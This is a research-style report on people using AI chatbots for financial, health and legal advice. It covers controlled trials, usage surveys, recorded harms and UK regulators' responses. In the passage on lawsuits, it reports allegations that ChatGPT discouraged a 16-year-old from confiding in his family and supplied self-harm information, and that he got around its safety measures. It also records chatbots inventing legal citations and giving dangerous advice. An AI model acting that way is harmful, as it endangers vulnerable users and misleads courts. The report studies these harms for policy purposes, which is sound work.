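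MoneyChatter was a weak stand-in for ChatGPT. Participants couldn't type anything and could only click on up to three prepared follow-up questions, whose answers a language model had written beforehand and FCA staff had selected. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well a live model would do, but it does reveal a problem that live chatbots share. A web page shows the headings of everything a saver might need to know, while a chatbot mostly answers what the saver asks. On average, people who opened MoneyChatter clicked on fewer than one of the three questions.

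The writing was probably not at fault. In a separate pilot, Ahmed and colleagues had two older OpenAI models define 241 financial terms, and FCA staff gave more than 90% of the definitions at least four out of five. The better model lowered the reading age from 14–16 to 9–10. Its worst flaw was childish imagery, such as explaining compound interest with multiplying "money fruit".

People who had used the chatbot were also more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, even though those who had only the chatbot had chosen worse accounts. A company that judged its service by customer satisfaction would have missed these worse choices.

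A much simpler tool did better in an FCA trial that Chak and colleagues published in 2022. Nearly 3,500 people decided how to repay several debts, and those who had an automated tool made significantly better choices. Bahr reports in *Debt management a 'promising domain' for robo-advice* that many would have paid more for the tool than it saved them, perhaps because juggling debts is tiring. Debt repayment suits software because the cheapest plan follows from a few numbers, and the tool could find it without a conversation. It was also easier for the tool to show a benefit because the other participants had to work out a plan alone.

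### Against people's usual sources

The most useful trial for regulators is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which let its control group do whatever they would normally do at home. It recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, including pneumonia, gallstones and a common cold, and agreed on whether the right response to each was to stay at home, see a GP, get urgent primary care, go to A&E or call an ambulance.

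Participants read a scenario as though the symptoms were their own, chose one of the five options and named any medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use their usual sources. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

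The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no user involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right service, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did far worse than the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right service. The control group chose the right service about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that nearly half of its answers included one.

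The result on services is the more important of the two, because for someone with a cough, going to the right place matters more than knowing the name of the illness. It suggests that AI gave people with internet access roughly no benefit. But the estimate is not very precise, because each group gave 600 answers and a trial would need about 1,550 per group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point improvement. Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

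Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them the user's first message left out something the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation the model gave the Australian emergency number.

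Users also left good advice out of their answers. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one. This was partly because the models typically suggested two or more conditions, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Users with no medical training had to choose from a mostly wrong list, and they did only slightly better than chance.

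The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient, a cheap and increasingly common way to test chatbots. The simulated patients chose the right service 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. The simulated results also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tested only with simulated users would have greatly overestimated how well its product worked.

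All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with current models and human participants. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, but on written cases with no users. A better model would know more medicine, but a lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle in 2024. It might also ask better questions, which could help a great deal.

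A repeat would be awkward to design, because a control group free to use its normal sources in 2026 would include many people who ask ChatGPT and others whose search engine shows them an AI summary. The researchers would have to ban AI for that group, as Kuta and colleagues did, and the comparison would then no longer be with what people usually do.

Participants earned £2.25 for reading about an illness they did not have. People who are really in pain may try harder or panic. They also know things about their own bodies that no scenario mentions, and can look at a rash or take their temperature if the chatbot asks.

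### Against a professional without AI

The largest trial gave AI to clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work there that doctors do in richer countries. The software reads clinicians' notes as they type and comments automatically if something looks wrong. An earlier comparison across nearly 40,000 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

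The follow-up trial measured whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and for 2.0% of the others.

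Those raw figures make the AI look slightly worse, but the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another saw 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI. The uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

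If the best estimate is right, the tool prevents five treatment failures for every 1,000 patients. The AI model cost four cents a patient, so each failure avoided would cost about $8, before the cost of building the software and training staff. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, which makes any improvement hard to see. The researchers calculated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

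Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes better in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of these cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in 28% of cases.

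The trial shows fairly little about patients using AI on their own, because its patients never saw the tool. A trained person had examined each one, asked the questions and written down the answers in medical language, work that users in the Oxford-led trial did badly. That person could also reject the 4% of the tool's advice that was unsafe. The results are better evidence about help from less qualified clinicians, where a cheap tool seems to improve decisions and might improve patients' health.

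Experienced doctors have had similar trouble using AI. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who had GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. But in a later trial by Goh's team, which tested decisions about managing patients instead of diagnosis, GPT-4 did improve doctors' scores. AI help seems to work better on some tasks than others, and nobody can yet reliably say which.

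Law students gain speed from AI more consistently than quality. In 2023 Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 law students do legal tasks with and without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but their work improved only slightly, and not on every task. Schwarcz and colleagues ran a larger trial with newer tools in 2025 and found clearer gains in quality, although one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, also led students to include some made-up material.

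Faster work could matter a great deal at a law centre that turns tenants away. Chien and Kim gave AI tools to American legal aid staff in a 2024 field study, and about nine in ten of those who responded said they had become more productive. Participants chosen at random to get extra support reported better results. Staff judged their own productivity, and the study did not measure whether more clients got help. Any extra clients would be getting a professional's advice, which has a higher value in the welfare formula than a chatbot's.

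Members of the public may be too ready to trust legal advice from AI. Schneiders and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to legal questions from ChatGPT and from lawyers without saying who had written which. Participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's answers than on the lawyers'. The study didn't test whether acting on the advice would have helped them.

### Model, question or trust

AI did best in the mental health trials, where the conversation is itself the treatment and a person can feel better without having to apply an answer later. In the trials where people had to make a decision, a good web page or an ordinary search did as well as AI or better, except in the trial of the debt tool, which did one narrow calculation. Such web pages and search are free and already available to most of the people regulators worry about, including the tenant in Leeds.

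The models' own errors caused part of the loss in the Oxford-led trial. Working alone, the three models chose the right service only 56% of the time, so users who always followed their advice would have raised their score from about 43% to about 56%. Newer models do better on medical tests, so that limit should be higher today.

Incomplete questions were a bigger problem, since a model can't take into account a symptom nobody mentions. This problem is the most promising one to fix, because a chatbot can ask for the missing details, just as a doctor would ask the tenant how long she has had her cough.

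Getting people to act on a good answer looks harder. Penda's tool appeared automatically, and trained clinicians still ignored sound advice. A single recommendation is probably easier to follow than a list of possibilities, but it does more damage if it is wrong, and for pensions and investments it can amount to regulated advice. A chatbot that lists options to avoid giving regulated advice leaves users to choose among them, which is the step that participants in these trials handled worst.

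More trust in the AI helps only if users can tell good advice from bad, so it would not have solved this problem. In the Oxford-led trial, some participants accepted an answer because the AI seemed confident, and one withheld details to test it. Testing it this way was sensible, but a patient with a real illness would take a risk by hiding symptoms.

AI companies could settle much of this themselves. They have enough users to run trials far larger than Penda's, which had 9,691 patients. A company could have its chatbot ask a random half of people with a cough how long they have had it, and then ask both halves a week later whether they had seen a doctor. The company would need the users' consent and an independent group to check the results, and many people would not reply. But the trial would still measure what people with real symptoms do after asking an AI.

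## Who uses AI for advice, and what harm has been recorded

Trials measure how AI advice affects their participants. Its effect on the whole population also depends on how many users would otherwise have had no advice (new users) and how many would have seen a professional (switchers). Most surveys measure only AI use and trust. A few come close to measuring what users would have done without AI, and the best of those concern health.

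### What users would otherwise have done

Gallup surveyed 5,660 American adults in late 2025 for West Health, a group of non-profits that wants to lower the cost of healthcare. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Of those who had done so in the past 30 days, 14% had skipped seeing a doctor or other provider because of what the AI told them. West Health estimates that these switchers represent about 14 million Americans. That looks too high, because West Health also estimates that 66 million Americans have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

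New users are harder to identify. In the same survey, 14% of recent users turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. Some probably gave both reasons, so the combined share is between 16% and 30%. If all of them would otherwise have gone without advice, there are one or two new users for every switcher, compared with about 17 in the invented example. On those numbers, AI advice has to be worth at least 32% to 47% as much as a professional's to do good overall.

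That threshold is probably too high, because some of the skipped visits were unnecessary. A patient who stays at home with a cold loses nothing and saves the fee. But she can't be sure it is a cold, and the survey doesn't distinguish her from someone who stayed at home with pneumonia.

More than half of users fall outside both groups because they use AI to research a question before or after seeing a doctor. The formula excludes them because they get professional advice either way. AI could help by preparing them for the appointment (46% of recent users felt more confident talking to a provider), or harm them by leading them to distrust a correct diagnosis. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

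In the UK, where seeing a doctor is free, King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) found that 15% of adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, though they might not have contacted one otherwise. The survey covered 2,093 people in March 2026. Among people who used AI for health, 39% said they weren't sure their problem was serious enough for a GP, and 25% said they were waiting too long for the NHS.

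In the same survey, 21% of those who had used AI for health had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. That is about 9% of all UK adults. But 76% of the same group said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the net effect, because the same person may have had both experiences and many of those who were encouraged would have gone anyway. For the tenant in Leeds, who has put up with a cough for five weeks, the encouragement could matter more than the risk of false reassurance.

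New users may be most common in mental health. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found that 30% of adults without health insurance had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of those with insurance. Of people who used AI for mental health, 42% later saw a professional about it, compared with 58% of those who used it for physical health. Among people with household incomes below $40,000 who used AI for physical or mental health, 32% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using it.

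The best data on legal advice come from an online survey of 3,287 people, run around the end of 2025 by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6% of the 233 had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users were less likely than other people with a dispute to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.

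If the chatbot users would otherwise have seen a solicitor as often as everyone else, AI replaced a solicitor for about 11% of them. The true figure could be lower, because chatbot users were younger and may have had smaller disputes. It could also be higher, because they used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for the others, and might have used solicitors more than average without AI.

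People's stated intentions suggest far more switching. Four in ten adults would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor (Rose, 2026, *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*). Many of them would never have hired a solicitor, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how many clients solicitors will lose.

The finance surveys did not cover what people would have done without AI. The FCA commissioned a survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026 for the review that Sheldon Mills led, and it found that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Around a third of those who had shopped for a pension or an investment in the past year had used AI to help, as had nearly half of the small group who had looked for debt advice. Of the people who asked AI about investments, 78% compared the answer with other information, 18% followed its suggestion and 13% spoke to a person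 at a financial firm.

Few of these people had a professional adviser to leave. AI users tend to be better off, but even in better-off households only about one person in eight takes regulated advice, so perhaps one in eight AI users could be switching from an adviser. The risk of switching is greater among people who already invest. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* describes a survey by the fund manager Fidelity International in which 23% of UK investors used generative AI and 40% used an adviser or wealth manager.

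### What users think protects them

In the April survey, 26% of consumers considered tools such as ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who already used AI for their finances. The survey also asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI system went wrong. The correct answer is that there is no formal route to complain, and the two wrong answers were that the firm must consider a complaint fairly and that the Financial Ombudsman Service would take the case.

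| Answer | All consumers | People who use AI for their finances |
|---|---|---|
| No formal route (correct) | 40% | 39% |
| Don't know | 39% | 20% |
| One or both wrong answers | 21% | 41% |

People who use AI for their finances were no better informed than everyone else, but were twice as likely to believe in a protection that doesn't exist. Using AI may have given them that impression, or people who think they are protected may be more willing to use it. The belief was also more common among regular users who trusted AI to avoid misleading them or to admit when it didn't know something. Of these, 39% thought they could complain, compared with 18% of regular users without that trust.

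Younger investors have similar misconceptions. On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. In the survey, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. Of the respondents, 44% believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they would get compensation from the ombudsman or the compensation scheme if the advice went wrong.

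The 44% were partly right, since a tool that a company sets up specifically to give financial advice would probably need the FCA's authorisation. A saver who asks her bank's chatbot and then ChatGPT the same question may not know that the rules differ. Mills reports that in focus groups FCA researchers ran in London and Leeds in March 2026, many participants assumed that safeguards were already in place.

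Someone who thinks the ombudsman will cover her losses has less reason to check an AI's answer or start with a small sum. In the July survey, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI, although 73% knew that AI can be wrong.

For *AI in Legal Services*, written for the Legal Services Board, Keating and Gosling (2026) held workshops with users of legal services in England and Wales and surveyed 1,000 people. Participants accepted that a free tool might be less good than a paid one, but not that it should be less safe. They thought users should be able to challenge bad advice and claim compensation even when they had paid nothing. Keating and Gosling point out that these protections are hard to reconcile with keeping the tools cheap. The Legal Services Board (2026) reports that 57% of the sample favoured compulsory regulation, with lower support among regular AI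 users.

### Who is missing

Older people use AI much less than younger people. King's College London found that 92% of UK adults aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot for some purpose, but only 46% of those aged 65 and over. In the JUSTICE survey, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds with a legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Fidelity's figure for investors over 55 was 5%. The tenant is 58, so on this evidence she probably won't ask a chatbot about her landlord or her pension, although people her age face some of the largest pension decisions.

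Chatbot users with legal disputes were also more likely than other people to be men and to have a job. The pattern for income is less clear. When the FCA described an AI service that would review a customer's finances and make suggestions, 25% of people in households with less than £15,000 a year said they would use it, compared with 48% of those with £100,000 or more. But 46% of people the survey classed as financially vulnerable also said they would. In American healthcare, people without money are among the most likely to turn to AI because they have nowhere else to go.

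These figures probably overstate how many people use AI. The British surveys used online panels, which miss people who are rarely online. Gallup reduced this problem by posting paper questionnaires to people without regular internet access.

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) warns that AI could deepen the justice gap, since the most excluded people benefit least. A wider gap is less worrying if some people gain and nobody loses, but people who don't use AI could lose if AI users take up more of a limited service. JUSTICE passes on anecdotal reports that advice charities are struggling with growing amounts of AI-generated paperwork. If a Citizens Advice caseworker spends an hour reading one client's 40-page chatbot letter, other clients wait longer for their appointments.

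JUSTICE also notes that County Court claims rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. It says this is only a correlation and that claims were relatively low at the start. Companies collecting debts in bulk bring a large share of these claims, so members of the public using chatbots are unlikely to account for most of the increase.

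### Patients and families

Medical journals have published a few cases in which AI advice seems to have harmed a patient. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

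The doctors never saw his conversation, but they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, which a doctor surely would have done. It's less clear what the man would have done without ChatGPT, since he had already decided to experiment on himself.

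A 2024 case report describes a more ordinary mistake. A 63-year-old man had double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT whether the two were related. The answer reassured him that the procedure could cause visual symptoms, so he stayed at home. When the problem returned about a day later, he went to hospital, where doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The symptoms pass, but the risk of a full stroke is highest in the first few days, so the delay was dangerous even though he came to no lasting harm. The surveys are meant to count cases like this, in which someone who might have sought care does not, at least at first, because of a chatbot's answer.

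The most serious allegations concern mental health. Digital Health Insights refers to several lawsuits alleging that AI tools encouraged or enabled suicides. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead in May 2025, and Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026.

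In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and gave him information that he used to harm himself. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had got around its safety measures and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The company introduced parental controls the month after the lawsuit.

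These lawsuits have made companies change their products, but they provide limited evidence about whether the chatbots caused the harm. A complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement ends the case before a court decides what the chatbot contributed. Both boys used the chatbots for many months, as much for company as for advice. Therabot's trial lasted four weeks and staff read every message, so it can't show how often relationships like these lead to harm.

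### Lawsuits over legal advice

American lawyers and regulators have mainly sued over claims that a product can replace a lawyer. DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", has faced a series of lawsuits over the unauthorised practice of law, according to researchers at Stanford Law School. A federal judge dismissed one of them, brought by a law firm, because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had harmed it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. The company agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Because the case was about the company's advertising, the regulator did not need to find a customer who had lost a case.

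In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and it wants OpenAI to pay what it spent dealing with her court filings. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit. The lawsuit is unusual because the user's opponent brought it. Bad legal advice can impose costs on the other side and the court as well as the user, but the welfare formula includes only users.

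### Invented cases in court

Harm from AI legal advice is easiest to document when someone cites a case that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By April 2026 it contained more than 1,200 decisions, about 800 of them American. People without a lawyer had submitted the invented material in more than half.

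The leading English ruling, made by the High Court in June 2025, concerned lawyers in two cases. In one, a barrister acting with a law centre for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, and the court did not accept her explanation. In the other, a man was claiming £89.4 million from a bank, and 18 of the 45 cases his side cited did not exist. He had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings.

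In the second case, the client supplied the legal research and his solicitor passed it on, the reverse of the usual order. Paying for a solicitor did not protect the client from the AI's mistakes.

Courts have been gentler with people who have no lawyer. Later in 2025, the Court of Appeal heard a family case in which a mother's written argument cited cases that an AI tool had made up. The court said that people without lawyers also have a duty to make sure the cases they cite are genuine. In a tax tribunal the same year, a father used AI to help write his appeal against a charge on high earners who receive child benefit. The cases he cited were real but did not support his argument, and he lost. The tribunal suggested safeguards, such as asking the tool to quote the relevant paragraphs and to say when it wasn't sure.

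It's hard to tell how much the AI harmed him. A good adviser might have saved him time by telling him not to appeal. But if he couldn't afford one, then without the AI he might have appealed anyway, with a worse argument.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026 (Dino, 2026, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*). The reports covered confidentiality, supervision and invented citations. There are more than 160,000 practising solicitors, so this is about one report for every 3,800 of them. Misuse may be more common than that, because the SRA hears only about cases that someone noticed and reported.

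### Why these records give no rate

Calculating a harm rate requires the number of people who took AI advice and the number harmed by it, and neither is available. A harm is recorded only if someone notices it, connects it to the AI and has a reason to report it. Fake legal citations are easily recorded because the other side's lawyers are paid to look up every case and judges publish their decisions. If a chatbot gives a saver bad advice about withdrawing her pension, nobody checks it, and by the time she discovers the mistake she may not remember where she got the idea. The records are therefore most complete for the errors that are easiest to catch, which aren't necessarily the most harmful.

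Chatbots may reduce the number of complaints. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that the Legal Ombudsman found AI more likely to discourage lawyers' unhappy clients from complaining than to encourage them. That could save people from pursuing hopeless complaints, but it could also stop good ones, and a body that relies on complaints would not know which kind it was missing.

The number of people who took the advice is just as important. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. With that many users, two case reports are consistent either with a system that hardly ever does harm or with one that harms thousands of people a week whose doctors never ask about chatbots. A growing count doesn't show how often harm occurs either. Charlotin's database could grow because AI tools invent more cases, because more people use them or because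 judges have learned to check.

Harm from having no advice is even less visible, although some of it appears in aggregate statistics. For example, about one in five people with cancer in England find out only after going to hospital as an emergency. But these figures don't identify which patients would have sought help sooner with better advice, and those patients have no company to sue.

7.0 million people without an adviser hold £10,000 or more entirely in cash. If half of them would be better off investing £10,000 of it in shares, and shares return four percentage points a year more than cash, they are together missing out on an average of £1.4 billion a year, and this loss would not show up in complaints to the ombudsman.

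This imbalance would mislead even a regulator who had no fear of blame. Suppose AI advice causes 1,000 serious losses a year and prevents 3,000. If courts, doctors and journalists record 5% of the losses it causes and none of those it prevents, the regulator's file will contain 50 cases against AI advice and none in its favour. A careful official relying on this file would restrict a service that prevents three times as many serious losses as it causes. If AI advice instead caused 3,000 losses and prevented 1,000, the file would look much the same, with 150 cases against and none in favour, so the regulator couldn't tell from it whether AI advice prevented more losses than it caused.

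### A reporting system that would give a rate

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. In the UK, doctors and patients can report suspected drug side effects through the Yellow Card scheme. A 2006 review of 37 studies estimated that such schemes typically miss more than nine in ten side effects. Regulators use the reports to spot problems they had not thought of, such as bromide poisoning. To find out how common a side effect is, researchers use medical records to compare everyone who was prescribed the drug with similar patients who weren't.

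Jessica Rusu, a senior official at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in October 2026 that firms should include significant AI failures and near misses in their reports of major incidents, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). That would help the FCA spot new problems at the firms it regulates, but general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit. Incident reports alone would also not give a rate of harm, which requires data on how much people use AI advice.

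The companies that run chatbots could supply the missing number of users, because they can classify conversations by subject. OpenAI has done this for suicide risk, estimating in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but finding out whether it helped them would require following up with them.

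Researchers could follow a random sample of users instead of waiting for reports. If they contacted 10,000 people a few months after a conversation about money and 1% had suffered a serious loss, they could estimate the true rate at between about 0.8% and 1.2%. That is precise enough to distinguish it from the 1.4% at which the invented service started to do more harm than good. People who had lost money might be more or less likely to reply than others, so the researchers would need a high response rate. They would also need to follow similar people with the same problem who did not ask AI, because some of them would have lost money too.

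Much of this could be added to existing surveys. If the FCA's next *Financial Lives* survey is as large as the last and 16% of the sample use AI for their finances, it will include nearly 2,900 users, along with thousands of people who face the same decisions without it. Two extra questions would be enough to start with: what people did after asking AI, and what they would have done without it. People guess badly about the second, but their answers would at least separate those who had an adviser to call from those who didn't.

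A survey would still miss losses that people don't know about, such as an unnecessary tax bill or a benefit they never claimed. To find these, researchers would need permission to link survey answers to tax and pension records. GPs could record whether a new patient had asked a chatbot first, as they already record whether patients smoke. Hospitals could then compare how long diagnosis took for patients with the same disease who had and hadn't asked a chatbot.

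## How regulators treat AI advice in finance, health and law

Regulators are deciding how to treat AI advice without follow-up data on how often it helps or harms people, because nobody yet collects such data. Most have left general-purpose AI alone and paid closer attention to products sold as sources of advice, which they license, test under supervision or, in a few American states, ban.

### Outside the perimeter

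If the tenant in Leeds asks ChatGPT where to move her £40,000 pension and it names a fund, the FCA does not regard the answer as regulated advice. According to EconoTimes, the FCA places general-purpose chatbots outside its remit but thinks tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it.

The FCA regulates activities rather than types of company, so a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" can need its permission, as Mills explains. But a company needs permission only if it carries on the activity by way of business. The FCA's position holds if a company that sells a general-purpose question-answering tool is not in the business of advising on investments, even when users ask about them.

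Fatchett, a lawyer, challenges the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* He tested it by asking several widely available AI models for advice on particular financial questions, and he thinks the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny".

The wording of the law gives him a good starting point. A company without authorisation gives regulated advice when it comments on the merits of buying a particular investment, even if the comment is not personal. ChatGPT's answer to the tenant names a particular fund and takes account of her age and plans, and she may pay OpenAI a monthly subscription. A person who gave the same answers to paying subscribers would very probably need authorisation.

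An AI company would have some defences. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court would have to decide whether the company gave advice that none of its staff wrote or saw. The law also exempts newspapers and information services whose main purpose is not to advise on investments, and a chatbot company could argue that its service is similar. Some exemptions cover overseas firms, though several big AI companies have offices in London.

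If a court agreed with Fatchett, the AI companies would be in serious trouble, because advising without authorisation is a crime. They would probably stop their systems from naming investments to British users rather than apply for authorisation and answer to the ombudsman. The tenant could still learn how funds differ, but she would have to pick one herself, the step that people in the trials handled worst.

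### The Mills Review and the FCA's reply

In July 2026 Mills recommended that the FCA review its perimeter within three to six months, so by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use general-purpose AI for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and whether companies are using AI to avoid regulation. It would also settle how the "by way of business" test applies to chatbots. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave both as they are.

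Mills uses the term "advice-like support" for highly personalised help from leading AI models that would count as regulated advice if it fell inside the regulatory perimeter. Under this definition, consumers may hear the same thing whether or not the help is regulated.

He also wants the FCA to prepare measures short of full authorisation. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can put a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to be authorised. Such rules could, for example, require any AI system that discusses investments to disclose payments from fund companies.

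General consumer law already applies to chatbots. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is a group of four UK regulators, including the FCA. In a case study for a business, DRCF (2025) explained that the law forbids traders from misleading consumers, by action or omission, in ways that may harm their economic interests. A chatbot company that led users to believe the ombudsman would cover their losses could therefore be breaking the law. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces these rules, and Mills suggests the FCA ask for the power to enforce them directly.

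His other recommendations mostly concern firms and the FCA itself. He wants closer coordination between regulators, monitoring of more autonomous AI, a larger FCA team to assess AI models, AI tools for FCA supervisors, and a framework for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. The FCA estimates that 11 million UK adults would be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set. Such agents matter for advice too, because they could act for people who get a good answer and do nothing about it. But an agent could also withdraw a whole pension and trigger the tax bill before the customer had time to ask anyone else.

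The FCA replied in October with *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, in which its chief data officer, Rusu (2026), set out how it would use the review. EconoTimes reported that the FCA was folding six of the seven recommendations into existing work, but did not name the seventh. Professional Adviser reported Rusu as saying that the answer on the perimeter was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out a campaign for new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

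The FCA can still act without new legislation. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), told technology companies in June that legislation "will never keep up" and that the regulator might move first. His example was Buy Now Pay Later lending, which took about six years to come under FCA regulation. In 2022, before that happened, the FCA used consumer law to get four of the lenders to change their contract terms.

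The FCA has so far asked AI companies only for disclaimers. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, quotes Rusu's request for "clear, proportionate and consistent" disclaimers that help people understand the limits of what a model tells them. The FCA set no deadline, and it can't use its own rules to make these companies comply as long as it considers them outside its remit.

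### Whether disclaimers change what people do

American adverts for investment funds must warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. In a 2010 experiment by Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, people who saw this warning were as keen to invest as people who saw no warning, and expected the same returns. A blunter warning that high returns generally don't last made people less keen to invest and lowered the returns they expected.

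Research on AI has found similar results. In 2024 Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began its answer with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested several measures, including a general disclaimer, on 400 people. The measures made people rely less on wrong answers, but mostly did not make them better at judging when to rely on the AI.

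A warning about a specific answer therefore looks more useful than a fixed disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. But such warnings require the AI to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and the chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test were highly confident about all 23 emergencies they missed.

The content of the warning also matters. Most young investors already know that "AI can make mistakes", and many are happy to invest on an AI's word alone anyway. Far fewer people know that they can't take a complaint about ChatGPT to the ombudsman, so a line telling them this would correct a common mistake. The FCA could test whether the line changes their decisions with an online experiment like the one it ran on MoneyChatter.

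AI companies have been dropping their warnings. Sharma and colleagues found that 26% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with about 1% in 2025. The models had improved a lot by then, so some of the warnings were probably no longer necessary, but the 2025 models still gave users wrong answers.

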